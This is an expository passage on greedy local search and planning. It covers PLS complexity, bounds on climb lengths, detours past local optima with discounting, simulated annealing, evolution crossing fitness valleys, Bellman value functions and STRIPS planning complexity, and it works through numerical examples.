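An agent that wants only a local optimum might find one faster by jumping around the landscape or by analysing the structure of the utility function. In 1988 David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced a class of problems called polynomial local search, or PLS, to study this possibility. A problem is in PLS if it asks for a local optimum and a computer can quickly produce a starting state, calculate the utility of any state, and find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

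A problem in PLS is complete for the class if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in PLS into it. A quick method for one complete problem would therefore give a quick method for every problem in PLS. Finding a local optimum on a landscape of yes/no features is complete even if features interact only in pairs. Most researchers doubt that quick methods exist for all of PLS, though nobody has proved that they don't. If the doubters are right, no method can quickly find a local optimum on every such landscape, whether it is greedy or plans ahead and considers detours.

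Completeness results apply to all methods but depend on this unproved assumption. A result about greedy agents alone does not need it. In *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019) point to known landscapes where every improving path from certain starting points is exponentially long.

A landscape can also be hard for every greedy agent but not for other methods. For example, dynamic programming can find the top of a chain like Kaznatcheev and Volgering's in polynomial time. It works along the chain and, for each setting of the features that link the groups so far to the next one, records the most that those groups can contribute. This lets it compare combinations of settings without moving through them.

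Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez believe that finding the top of a semismooth landscape is strictly easier than PLS-complete problems, but still too hard for any polynomial-time method.

### Structures that keep climbs short

If the n features don't interact, every improving move corrects a feature for good, so no climb takes more than n moves. Kaznatcheev and colleagues proved a larger limit for yes/no features that interact only in pairs, when the graph of those interactions is a tree (it has no loops). Every improving path then has at most n(n + 1)/2 moves, or 210 for twenty features, even with the worst choice of moves. The maximum length also grows no faster than the square of n if no feature interacts with more than two others.

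These conditions are hard to relax. If each feature has three settings instead of two, an exponentially long improving path can exist even when the graph is a simple line. With two settings, such a path can exist once the graph has loops, even if no feature interacts with more than three others.

Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, proves a guarantee that allows loops. Let n be the number of features and k the smallest number of them that we must fix so that the others no longer interact. For example, if a household's choice of city affects the value of everything else it decides, and nothing else interacts, then k = 1. Steepest ascent takes at most

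2^(2k)·(n − k + 1)

moves, and an agent that picks its improving moves at random takes on average at most

2^k·n(n − k).

The proof for steepest ascent starts with the number of changes to the n − k ordinary features. The k special features have 2^k joint settings, and under each one the ordinary features contribute independently. Because steepest ascent corrects the most valuable ordinary features first, it changes them at most n − k times under each joint setting, even if it leaves that setting and comes back. This gives a total of at most 2^k·(n − k) changes to ordinary features. Between consecutive changes of this kind, only the special features change, and the agent cannot return to a joint setting because its utility keeps rising, so it makes at most 2^k − 1 moves.

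Kaznatcheev also constructs landscapes with a start from which every improving path has at least (9/128)·2^k·(n − k) moves. For a hundred features, the three formulas give:

| k | Steepest ascent, at most | Random improving moves, at most on average | Every path in the hard example, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,272 | 77,600 | 55 |
| 10 | about 95 million | about 9.2 million | 6,480 |
| 20 | about 89 trillion | about 8.4 billion | about 5.9 million |

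The second and third columns give upper limits, so they don't show which rule is faster on a given landscape. The last column shows that no greedy rule can avoid exponential growth in k. But if k stays small, the climb remains manageable as n grows, and the agent doesn't need to know which features are special.

### Steepest ascent compared with random improving moves

Choosing at random among the improving moves can take far fewer moves than always choosing the best one. On the winding landscape with four features, random choice takes about 4.7 moves on average from 0000, while steepest ascent takes six. The difference becomes enormous on larger winding landscapes.

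On these landscapes the last two features are better on, whatever the others are. Once they are on, the best settings of the two before them no longer depend on anything earlier, and so on back to the first pair. We can therefore order the features so that correcting the first wrong one is always an improvement, and no improving move undoes the correct features before it. With n features there are at most n improving moves, so an agent that chooses among them at random corrects the first wrong feature with probability at least 1/n. On average, it needs at most n moves to correct that feature and at most n² to correct them all. For forty features, that is at most 1,600 moves on average, compared with 2,097,150 for steepest ascent.

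Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez call landscapes with such an order conditionally smooth, and prove a sharper version of this bound. Haken and Luby's landscape is conditionally smooth, so random improving moves are quick there too. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez also show that a greedy agent can get most of the benefit by choosing at random only occasionally. If it follows steepest ascent nine times out of ten and otherwise picks a random improving move, the bound on the average number of moves is only ten times higher than if it always chose at random.

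Choosing improving moves at random does not always prevent a slow climb, however. Other researchers have constructed semismooth landscapes on which random improving moves are slow, and on the chain of Kaznatcheev and Volgering there is never more than one improving move to choose from.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The long climbs described here start from particular states on landscapes that mathematicians designed to be difficult. They show that greedy search can be slow even with one local optimum and few interactions, but not how often long climbs occur. Steepest ascent in a random ordering and the simulated walks on the measured *E. coli* landscape took only a few moves, partly because they stopped early at local optima, so they don't show how long a climb to a distant peak would take.

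An exponentially long climb also requires an agent that can distinguish exponentially many levels of utility, since every move must reach a higher level. A person who can tell apart only a hundred levels of satisfaction can make at most 99 improving moves, however many features her life has. The constructions meet this requirement by making contributions grow exponentially from group to group. In the windmill, each pair of triangles has contributions eleven times as large as those of the pair before. If all contributions are whole numbers of modest size, the range of possible utilities limits the length of every climb.

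Biologists have usually assumed that a population soon reaches a local peak if its fitness landscape doesn't change. The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues describes earlier work by Kaznatcheev that challenges this assumption with biologically reasonable landscapes whose peaks evolution cannot reach in polynomial time. A population on such a landscape would, for practical purposes, keep improving indefinitely. It is unknown whether many real landscapes are like this. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez suggest that where biologists have strong grounds for believing that evolution is efficient, they can rule out landscapes on which it would be slow.

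## Getting through worse states to better ones

A greedy agent never accepts a loss, and it always takes an improvement when no other is available. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Jon Elster describes the two abilities that such an agent lacks, which he calls waiting and the use of indirect strategies. His example is natural selection, which he pictures as a machine that accepts or rejects mutations as they arrive. To wait, the machine would have to reject a favourable mutation in order to accept an even better one later. To use an indirect strategy, it would have to accept an unfavourable mutation in order to accept a very favourable one later.

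Elster illustrates both waiting and indirect strategies with a protein that has three forms, A, B and C. In the example of waiting, B is better than A and C is better than B. A single mutation can turn A into either B or C, but no single mutation can turn B into C. If B arises first, it spreads, and C is then out of reach. His example of indirect strategies has the same structure as the three-state example.

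According to Elster, people use both indirect strategies and waiting. Investors use an indirect strategy when they give up consumption now to consume more later. A patent system is a form of waiting, since it slows the spread of existing inventions so that there will be more to spread. Elster traces the idea to Leibniz, who compared appetite to a stone that falls by the straightest path towards the centre of the earth and breaks on rocks it could not foresee.

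### Improvements that cannot be undone

A couple own a plot with room for one building. They prefer a workshop to a garage, and a garage to an empty plot. They can build the garage now, but permission for a workshop takes a year, and once the garage is up they can't afford to pull it down. If they greedily take the first improvement available, they build the garage and never get the workshop. Planning ahead means leaving the plot empty for a year so that they can build the workshop.

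Waiting differs from a detour because the plot is never worse than it was at the start. The couple lose only the year's use of a garage they could have had.

Once they have built the garage, planning doesn't help either, because no sequence of moves leads to the workshop any more. The garage is now the best state they can reach. The warehouse supervisor who wanted to be an electrician was in a better position, because she could go back to the shop and start again. A hasty improvement leads only to a detour if the agent can undo every move. Otherwise, the agent may need to look ahead before accepting an improvement as well as before accepting a loss.

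### Finding the least bad detour

An agent at a local optimum may want the detour whose worst state is as good as possible. If every move is reversible, it can find this detour from the preference ordering alone. It starts with an empty diagram and adds states one at a time, from best to worst, connecting each new state to any neighbours already there. It stops when its starting state is connected to a better one. The last state added is the worst one it has to visit.

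Suppose the tenant who wants a flat by the sea has six possible homes. She can exchange her own flat for a room inland, that room for a flat inland, that flat for a room by the sea, and that room for the flat by the sea. She can also move from her own flat to a friend's sofa, and from the sofa to the flat by the sea. She can reverse any of these moves.

| State added, best first | Neighbours already there | Connected groups |
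|---|---|---|
| 1. Flat by the sea | none | {1} |
| 2. Her own flat | none | {1}, {2} |
| 3. Room by the sea | 1 | {1, 3}, {2} |
| 4. Flat inland | 3 | {1, 3, 4}, {2} |
| 5. Room inland | 2 and 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |

Until she adds the room inland, the places she has already added don't connect her own flat to the flat by the sea, so every path between them must include that room or something worse. Adding the room completes a path that includes nothing worse than it, so she never needs to add the sofa, which comes sixth.

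Ferreira, Fontanari and Stadler use this procedure to map whole landscapes in *Landscape statistics of the low autocorrelated binary string problem*. They rank states from the lowest energy (best) to the highest, so local optima are the bottoms of valleys. A state added to the diagram is a local optimum if it has no neighbours there, and a saddle point if it connects separate valleys. Once all the valleys have joined, the result is a "barrier tree", which shows the saddle on the least bad path between any two local optima. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls the procedure a flooding algorithm and notes that the tree may not be unique if states tie. Ties can change which state is the saddle, but not how good the saddle is.

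When some moves are one-way, the agent also has to check, after adding each state, whether a path now runs in the right direction, because states can be connected by moves it can't make.

Mountaineers use the same idea to measure how independent a summit is. A summit's prominence is the least a walker must descend from it to reach higher ground. K2 is 8,611 metres high and has a prominence of 4,017 metres. The South Summit of Everest is higher, at 8,749 metres, but has a prominence of only 11 metres because the main summit is next to it. The height of a local optimum is therefore a poor guide to how far one must descend to reach a better state.

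### When a detour is worth making

The ordering shows which detour is least bad, but not whether the agent should make it. Let the three states A, B and C be worth 5, 2 and 9 per period. The agent can stay in A forever, or spend one period in B and then stay in C. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each later period's utility once more. Staying is worth

5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ),

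and going through B is worth

2 + 9δ + 9δ² + … = 2 + 9δ/(1 − δ).

The detour is better if the discount factor δ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If the states are instead worth 5, −100 and 6, their order is the same, but δ must exceed 105/106, or about 0.991. A planner with a δ of 0.9 takes the first detour but not the second.

In general, let L be the loss per period from being in B instead of A, and G the gain per period from being in C instead of A. The detour pays if

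δ > L/(L + G).

Adding the same number to all three utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change this threshold. Other changes that preserve the ordering can move it anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent must spend k periods in B, δᵏ, rather than δ, must exceed L/(L + G). With utilities of 5, 2 and 9, spending three periods in B raises the threshold for δ from 0.43 to about 0.75.

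The length of a period matters too. Someone whose discount factor is 0.95 per year would not spend a year in a state worth −100 to get from a state worth 5 to one worth 6. But she would spend a day there, since her discount factor per day is about 0.9999.

Waiting involves the same kind of calculation. If the empty plot is worth 0 a year, the garage 4 and the workshop 6, the couple should wait for permission only if their yearly discount factor is above 2/3.

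The least bad detour may also be worse than another one. If the tenant's six homes are worth 9, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0 per period, from best to worst, the path over the sofa is worth taking when δ is above 5/9. Whenever it is worth taking, it beats the least bad detour because it gets her to the sea two periods earlier. If the sofa is worth −20 instead, the ordering of the homes stays the same, but the least bad detour is better at every discount factor, and it is worth taking when δ is above about 0.71.

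A ranking of states leaves out any cost of moving between them. Attouch and Soubeyran (2009), in *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes*, model an agent that makes an improving move only if the benefit is at least some fraction of the cost of moving. The benefit is the gain per period multiplied by the time the agent can enjoy it. Suppose an agent that counts the full cost can move from a state worth 5 per period to one worth 6, and will enjoy the new state for ten periods. The benefit is 10, so the agent stays put if the move costs more than that. They show that such an agent can stop before reaching a local maximum. A ranking of states may therefore not be enough to predict where an agent will stop, even if it only makes improving moves.

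### Uncertain outcomes

An ordering of states also isn't enough to rank plans whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan leads to the best of four states with probability 0.5 and to the third best with probability 0.5. A second plan leads to the second best with probability 0.99 and to the worst with probability 0.01. If the four states are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, the expected utility of the first plan is 5.5 and that of the second is 8.91. If they are worth 10, 2, 1 and 0, the expected utility of the first plan is still 5.5, but that of the second is only 1.98.

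If we use the ranks as utilities, scoring the states 4, 3, 2 and 1, the plans come out almost equal, at 3 and 2.98, but only because we have assumed equal gaps between neighbouring states. The ordering alone is enough to compare plans only in special cases, such as when one plan is at least as likely as the other to reach each level or better.

Many detours carry this kind of risk. Suppose that after one period in B the agent gets to C with probability p, and otherwise stays in B forever. The detour then has the higher expected utility if

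pδ > L/(L + G).

If an agent in a state with utility 5 must pass through a state with utility 2 to reach one with utility 9, and its discount factor is 0.9, the move is worthwhile only if it has at least a 48% chance of reaching the better state. If the utilities are instead 5, −100 and 6, the move isn't worthwhile even if the agent is certain to reach the better state.

### Larger steps and fresh starts

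An agent can also get past a local optimum without planning a route, for example by taking larger steps. The family that wanted a house in the country and a car was stuck because each change alone made things worse, but it could make both at once. *Search space analysis with Wang-Landau sampling and slow adaptive walks* (2011) suggests measuring the barrier between two local optima by the step size needed to cross it, which is two for the family, instead of by the fitness that must be lost along the way.

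Larger steps give the agent more options to examine. With twenty yes/no features, a state has 20 neighbours if the agent can change one feature at a time, 210 if it can change up to two, and 616,665 if it can change up to ten. Such steps must also be possible. The tenant, for example, has no move that takes her straight to the sea.

An agent can also climb greedily from many random states and keep the best result. It eventually reaches the best state if some starts lead there. If each climb succeeds with probability q, it needs 1/q climbs on average. But q can be tiny, as in a problem made of N separate copies of the three-state example, with reversible moves and utilities that add up. Steepest ascent solves a copy that starts in B or C and gets stuck in one that starts in A, so a climb from a random state solves all of them with probability (2/3)ᴺ. The agent then needs about 3,300 climbs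 on average for twenty copies and about 640 million for fifty. Each restart also discards the copies that the previous climb solved.

Restarts suit a search among candidate solutions, where the quality of the final answer is what matters. Evaluating a bad state takes only computing time, because nobody has to live in it. Restarts are less useful for improving a person's life, since she can rarely start again from a random point.

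### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is a search method that sometimes accepts a worse state. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed it in 1983, and Černý did so independently in 1985. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain that it imitates the slow cooling of a solid, which can settle into a state of minimum energy. At each step, the search picks a neighbour of the present state at random. If the neighbour is at least as good, it moves there. If the neighbour is worse by d, it moves there with probability

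e^(−d/T),

where T is a number called the temperature. At a high temperature the search wanders almost at random, and at a temperature near zero it almost never accepts a loss. A cooling schedule lowers the temperature over time.

The three-state example shows why the temperature has to change. Let A, B and C be worth 5, 2 and 9, and make the moves reversible. In B, the search considers A or C with equal probability. In A and in C, which have one neighbour each, it considers moving to B at half of the steps. If the temperature stays constant, the results are:

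| Temperature | Chance of accepting the loss from A to B | Average steps from A to C | Long-run share of time in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 13 | 73% |
| 1 | 5% | 82 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | about 1,600 | 99.97% |

At a high temperature, the search finds C quickly but keeps leaving it, while at a low temperature it takes a long time to reach C but then stays there. Starting at a high temperature and cooling slowly is meant to let the search find C quickly and stay there.

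Bruce Hajek worked out in 1988 how slow the cooling must be, in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*. The depth of a local optimum is the smallest drop in utility, measured from that optimum, that allows the search to reach a better state. Let D be the depth of the deepest local optimum short of the top. If the temperature at step t is

T(t) = c/log(1 + t),

then the probability that the search is at the top tends to 1 if and only if c is at least D.

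Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain this informally. In their setup lower values are better, so a local optimum is the bottom of a valley. Each attempt to escape a valley of depth D succeeds with a probability of about e^(−D/T), which equals (1 + t)^(−D/c) under Hajek's schedule. If c is at least D, these probabilities add up to infinity, and the search escapes however late it gets stuck. If c is smaller, their sum is finite, so the search may never escape.

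D is the same whether we measure the drop needed to reach any better state or the drop needed to reach the top. Each drop of at most D lets the search reach a higher level, so it can repeat this until it reaches the top without ever falling more than D below where it began. The same condition appears in other settings. *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) uses a corresponding depth for continuous spaces, and *Mathematical aspects of the Digital Annealer's simulated annealing algorithm* (2023) proves the condition for a newer algorithm, while noting that this doesn't show it performs better.

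For utilities of 5, 2 and 9, D is 3, and a schedule with c = 3 cools to a temperature of 1 after about 19 steps. For utilities of 5, −100 and 6, D is 105, and a schedule with c = 105 takes about 4 × 10⁴⁵ steps to reach that temperature. Annealing involves no planning, but it depends on the sizes of losses, as a planner's choice does. Ferreira and colleagues also describe a measure called difficulty, which divides the depth of each local optimum by how far it falls short of the top and takes the largest result. Difficulty is closely related to the best possible speed of annealing. In the three-state example it is L/G, which also determines the discount threshold. It is 3/4 for the first set of utilities and 105 for the second.

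Hajek's theorem guarantees that the search gets to the top in the long run, but not in a useful time. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that a search at a constant temperature, or even a random walk that ignores utility, will also visit the top eventually. For very long runs, the known bounds on the probability of missing it are better for the random walk than for annealing. The constants in these bounds are so large that the bounds don't show annealing to be better than checking every state. Cohn and Fielding (1999), in *Simulated annealing*, report that practitioners consider schedules with a guarantee too slow and usually prefer those without one.

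The evidence for annealing is better in particular cases. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe an example by Hajek with N separate three-setting problems, much like the copies of the three-state example. With a suitable constant temperature, the average time to reach the top grows only polynomially with N, which beats both random restarts and checking all 3ᴺ states. Solving each part separately would be faster still, but annealing can be used without knowing that the parts are separate. David Johnson and colleagues compared annealing with other methods on four standard problems and found mixed results. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, annealing beat repeated greedy search with simple moves but lost to a specialised method that varied its step size as it ran.

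### Does evolution cross valleys?

Elster argues that human choice differs from natural selection because people can wait and use indirect strategies. His argument assumes that mutations are small and arrive one at a time, and that selection accepts exactly those that help the organism in which they first occur. He sets aside genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is, and allows for exceptions, such as a duplicated gene that may become inactive and then mutate into something better than the original. He claims that biologists have no general reason to presume that selection reaches a global maximum, whereas a person's failure to reach one needs explaining.

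In a finite population, a slightly harmful mutation can spread to every member by chance, through genetic drift. A standard formula for organisms with one copy of each gene gives a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% about a 0.3% chance of taking over a population of 100, roughly a third of the chance of a harmless one. In a population of 1,000, the chance is about four in a hundred billion. Srivastava and colleagues explain that when such losses of fitness are possible and mutations are rare, evolution never stops at a peak. Under certain conditions it settles into a pattern where the time spent at each genotype depends only on fitness, much like annealing at a constant temperature, with a smaller population corresponding to a higher temperature.

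Large populations can also cross a valley by stochastic tunnelling. Most members stay at the peak while a few carry the harmful mutation. If one of these few acquires a second mutation that makes it fitter than the rest, its descendants take over. The population as a whole never passes through the worse state. Srivastava and colleagues report that, for a given mutation rate, populations above a certain size cross mainly by tunnelling, even when the valley is several mutations wide. In one simulated landscape with many sites, the population tunnelled from peak to peak at longer and longer intervals.

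Srivastava and colleagues describe work in which the first peak that a population reached was often highest, on average, at an intermediate population size. Larger populations favoured the biggest improvements and explored less. Recombination, which mixes the genes of different individuals, speeds up the climb by bringing helpful mutations together. But once most of the population is at a peak, recombination breaks up the rare combinations that could escape it.

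Elster's example of waiting also depends on mutations arriving one at a time. In a large population, mutants of forms B and C may both be present before either has spread widely, and C is then likely to take over even if B appeared first. In a small population, the first copies of B may die out by chance, so the population can still move to C. Either way, the population can reach C, as it would have by waiting.

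So evolution can cross valleys, and Elster's description of a machine that cannot accept an unfavourable mutation is too strong for real populations. But he is right that later possibilities exert no selective pressure now. If C were worse than A, a planner in A would no longer go to B. Mutants of form B would still arise just as often, and drift would make them just as common as before, because the value of C has no effect until some organism has that form.

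## How a planner chooses a path

A planner in A, unlike natural selection, considers C before reaching it. It usually does this by backward induction, settling the last choice first and then reasoning back to the present one.

### Working back from the end

Suppose again that states A, B and C are worth 5, 2 and 9 per period, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can move from A to B and from B to C, or stay where it is. Each period it receives the utility of its current state, and a move takes effect in the next period.

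Suppose first that the process ends after a known number of periods. In the last period the agent has no choices left, so A, B and C are worth 5, 2 and 9. With two periods left, an agent in A gets 5 now, and then either another 5 by staying or 2 by going to B. Staying is better, and makes A worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. An agent in B should go to C, which makes B worth 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1. With three periods left, an agent in A should therefore go to B, because B will be worth 10.1 in the next period and A only 9.5.

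| Periods left | A | B | C | Best choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | none |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 17.1 | stay |
| 3 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 24.4 | go to B |
| 4 | 20.7 | 24.0 | 31.0 | go to B |
| 10 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 58.6 | go to B |
| no end | 79.7 | 83 | 90 | go to B |

If there is no last period, backward induction has nowhere to start. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, takes its place. The value V(x) of a state is its utility u(x) for one period plus the discounted value of the best state the agent can be in next:

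V(x) = u(x) + δ · max V(y),

where y can be x itself or any state in M(x). An agent in C has nowhere better to go, so V(C) = 9 + 0.9 × V(C), which gives V(C) = 90. An agent in B should go to C, so V(B) = 2 + 0.9 × 90 = 83. In A, the agent gets 5 + 0.9 × 83 = 79.7 by going to B, and only 50 by staying forever, so V(A) = 79.7.

The agent prefers A to B, but B has the higher value because C is one move away from it.

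We can also approach these values by adding more periods to the table. With n periods left, where n is at least 3, each entry is below its final value by 90 × 0.9ⁿ, which is less than 1 once n reaches 43.

### Greedy choice on a value function

An agent in A that compares values instead of utilities moves to B, because 83 is more than 79.7, and then to C. Like any greedy agent, it looks only at neighbouring states, yet it behaves like an optimal planner. In general, according to *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013), a way of acting is optimal if and only if it is greedy with respect to the true value function.

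"Greedy" here means steepest ascent, or taking the move that increases value the most. Suppose an agent in a state worth 0 per period can move to a state worth 8.5 per period or to one worth 9, and can't leave either. Its present state has a value of 81, and the other two have values of 85 and 90. Both moves are improvements, but only the move to the state with a value of 90 is optimal.

If staying put is always possible, value never falls along an optimal path, because the agent would rather stay than move to a state of lower value. A worthwhile detour therefore passes through less preferred states without any drop in value. A value function can still have a local optimum below its maximum. If states A, B and C have utilities of 5, −100 and 6 and the discount factor is 0.9, their values are 50, −46 and 60, and an agent in A stays there. Staying is the right choice, since the detour through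 B to C is worth making only at discount factors above 0.991.

The standard terms for sequential decisions match the ideas used here as follows:

| Idea | Standard term | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | reward function | 5, 2 and 9 |
| Available moves | transition function | A to B, B to C, or stay |
| Value | value function | 79.7, 83 and 90 |
| Behaviour | policy | in A go to B, in B go to C, in C stay |

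A reward function ranks states and also sets how much their rewards differ. *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that a policy usually approximates greedy steps on the value function, not the reward function.

Changing the available moves changes the values but not the rewards:

| Available moves | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, B to C | 79.7 | 83 | 90 |
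| A to B, B to C, A to C | 86 | 83 | 90 |
| A to B | 50 | 20 | 90 |

Arrows drawn from lower to higher values would therefore be forecasts, not wishes.

### What errors in the values cost

Agents rarely know the true values, so they have to estimate them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two families of methods for solving the Bellman equation. Dynamic programming requires a model of the moves and rewards, and updates every state in each round. Reinforcement learning needs only a sample of moves and their results, and updates one state at a time, but it converges more slowly.

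Suppose that every estimate is within ε of the true value, and that the agent always makes the move that looks best. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that it does worse than an optimal planner by at most

2δε/(1 − δ).

To see why, take the state where the agent's loss is largest, and call that loss L. The agent picks a worse next state only if it looks at least as good as the best one. Each of the two estimates can be wrong by ε, so the true values differ by at most 2ε. These values are discounted by one period, so the agent loses at most 2δε by choosing the worse state. Later mistakes add at most δL. So L ≤ 2δε + δL, and solving for L gives the bound L ≤ 2δε/(1 − δ).

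The bound is 2ε with a discount factor of 0.5, 18ε with 0.9, and 198ε with 0.99. A patient agent can lose more because it may repeat the same mistake in every period, and it gives later losses nearly as much weight as early ones.

In the three-state example, suppose the agent overrates A by 1.65 and underrates B by 1.65. Both look worth 81.35, so an agent that stays when there is a tie never leaves A and gets 50 instead of 79.7. The loss of 29.7 is exactly 18 × 1.65, so no smaller bound would hold in general. Errors of about 2% in the estimates reduce what the agent gets by 37%. If the errors were all smaller than 1.65, the agent would lose nothing, because B would still look better than A.

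Singh and Yee extend the result to agents that also misjudge the utilities. If the utilities are wrong by up to α, the bound rises by 2α/(1 − δ). *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the original bound for risk-sensitive agents, which don't judge uncertain outcomes by their average alone.

An agent can't calculate ε without knowing the true values, but it can bound ε by putting its estimates through the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once and seeing how much they change. If no estimate changes by more than Δ, then ε is at most Δ/(1 − δ). This bound always holds but can be very loose. In the example with the tie, if the agent has the value of C right, the largest change is about 3.1, which guarantees only that ε is at most 31.

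Singh and Yee also warn that an agent can lose little value and still be far from success. With a discount factor of 0.45, the detour through B is barely worthwhile. An agent that never leaves A gets a value of 9.09 instead of 9.21, a loss of about 1%, but never reaches the state it most prefers.

### The cost of planning

A planner could also compare whole paths without a value function. If every state has b available moves, there are bᵈ sequences of d moves. With ten moves available in each state, there are ten billion sequences of ten moves.

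Many of these sequences lead to the same states, and backward induction saves work by storing one value for each state. With twenty yes/no features, there are about ten trillion ways to make ten changes in a row, but only 1,048,576 states. Adding a period to the value table takes about 22 million comparisons. This helps only when there are few enough states to store a value for each one, and with fifty features there are already too many. Rawat says that this "curse of dimensionality" limits exact dynamic programming to small problems, or to large ones that we can reduce to small ones.

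A cleverer method might find a plan without checking every state or path. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) examines how far this is possible. STRIPS is a format for planning problems in which a state is a list of conditions that are true or false. Each move has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can make it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards.

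Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method can solve them, though nobody has proved it. Bylander's result holds even if the planner knows the starting state and the exact effect of every move, and even if no move has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

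Planning is difficult partly because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, takes at least 1,048,575 moves with twenty discs. A computer can still check whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. To find out whether 1,024 moves are enough to get from one state to another, it tries every state as a halfway point and checks, in the same way, whether 512 moves are enough for each half. After ten rounds of halving, it only has to check single moves. It never stores more than about ten halfway points at once, but it may have to try an enormous number of them.

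A polynomial-time planning method exists if moves have no preconditions, or if each move has only positive preconditions and changes one condition. A slightly modified version of the "blocks world", in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, meets the second restriction. The arm can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This plan may be longer than necessary, but Bylander cites proofs that finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is likely to exist for that task.

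*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which every move has one precondition and one effect. Deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard here too, but nobody knows whether it is as hard as planning in general, or whether the shortest plans can be exponentially long. A computer search showed that with five conditions (32 states), the shortest plan between two states never needs more than 29 moves. With six conditions (64 states), the limit is 39.

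Bylander argues that a theory requiring intractable computations can't explain intelligence, since no intelligent creature has time to carry them out. If he is right, a model of an agent that always finds the best path can describe what the agent aims for, but not how it thinks. However, his results concern the hardest problems of each kind, and an agent may mostly face easier ones.

Planning also depends on the agent's model of the world. If the agent predicts the result of each move correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, a plan of five moves goes as predicted 77% of the time and a plan of twenty moves 36% of the time. The agent can reduce the effect of these errors by replanning after every move, but it may already have entered a bad state that it expected to leave quickly.

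### Looking a few moves ahead

Many agents avoid most of this effort by planning only a few moves ahead. Suppose a woman owns a café, which is worth 5 per period to her, but would rather own a restaurant, which is worth 9. To get it, she must spend one period closed for building work, worth 2, and then one period open with few customers, worth 3.

If she looks two moves ahead and judges each path by its last state, she sees only the building work and the empty restaurant, so she keeps the café. Looking three moves ahead, she also sees the successful restaurant, so she closes for building work. No fixed depth is enough for every problem, because a path could always have one more bad stage before the good one.

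Looking four moves ahead could make her worse off. With four moves, she could wait one period before closing and still have the restaurant at the end of the path. If she judges paths only by their last states, she will rank waiting and starting now equally. If she also breaks ties by waiting and makes a new plan each period, she will wait forever.

She can avoid this by adding up the discounted utilities along each path. Planning three moves ahead is then not enough, because those moves include two bad periods and only one period of the restaurant. With a discount factor of 0.9, three more periods of the café are worth 12.2 to her, and the path to the restaurant is worth 10.8. Over four periods, the café is worth 15.5 and the path to the restaurant 16.7, so she starts the building work.

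A better remedy is to add an estimate of the value of the last state on each path, which stands in for everything that happens later. The same reasoning as in Singh and Yee's proof shows what this achieves. If the estimates are within ε of the true values and the agent's model is exact, planning d moves ahead limits the loss to

2δᵈε/(1 − δ).

The value estimates matter less as d grows because the agent uses them only for what happens after d moves. But deeper planning takes more computation and relies more on the model. The following figures assume a discount factor of 0.9, ten available moves in each state, and a 95% chance of predicting each move correctly.

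| Moves ahead | Largest loss from value errors (with an exact model) | Sequences to compare | Chance that the whole forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18ε | 10 | 95% |
| 3 | 14.6ε | 1,000 | 86% |
| 5 | 11.8ε | 100,000 | 77% |
| 10 | 7.0ε | 10 billion | 60% |
| 20 | 2.4ε | 10²⁰ | 36% |

Deep planning is therefore less necessary when value estimates are good, and safer when the model is good. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds how much value an agent can lose when both contain errors. If the agent looks only one move ahead, the loss from a wrong model grows with the range of possible values. Suppose the values run from 20 to 90, each move has two possible outcomes, and the agent misjudges their probabilities by one percentage point. With a discount factor of 0.9, that error alone can lose the agent up to 12.6 in value.

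Subgoals also shorten the search. With ten moves to choose from at each step, there are a trillion sequences of twelve moves. If the agent knows which states it should reach after four moves and after eight, it can plan each third separately and compare only 30,000 sequences.

The difficulty is choosing the right subgoals. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) describes a program, FF, that sorts its goals into an order and works through them. In the blocks world, this divides the task into small parts, but while FF is working on the early goals, it may put blocks onto stacks that it must later take apart. In a 2000 planning competition, FF solved about two thirds of the harder blocks-world tasks. It solved one task with fifty blocks in 1.27 seconds. Another program took 892 seconds on that task but solved every task in the set.

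### Searching outward for a better state

FF's main search method is enforced hill-climbing. The program checks all the states it can reach from its current state in one move, then in two, and so on, until it finds one strictly better than the current state. It adds the path to that state to its plan and starts again from there. If the nearest better state is one move away, this is an ordinary greedy step. Otherwise, the path goes through states that are no better than the current one.

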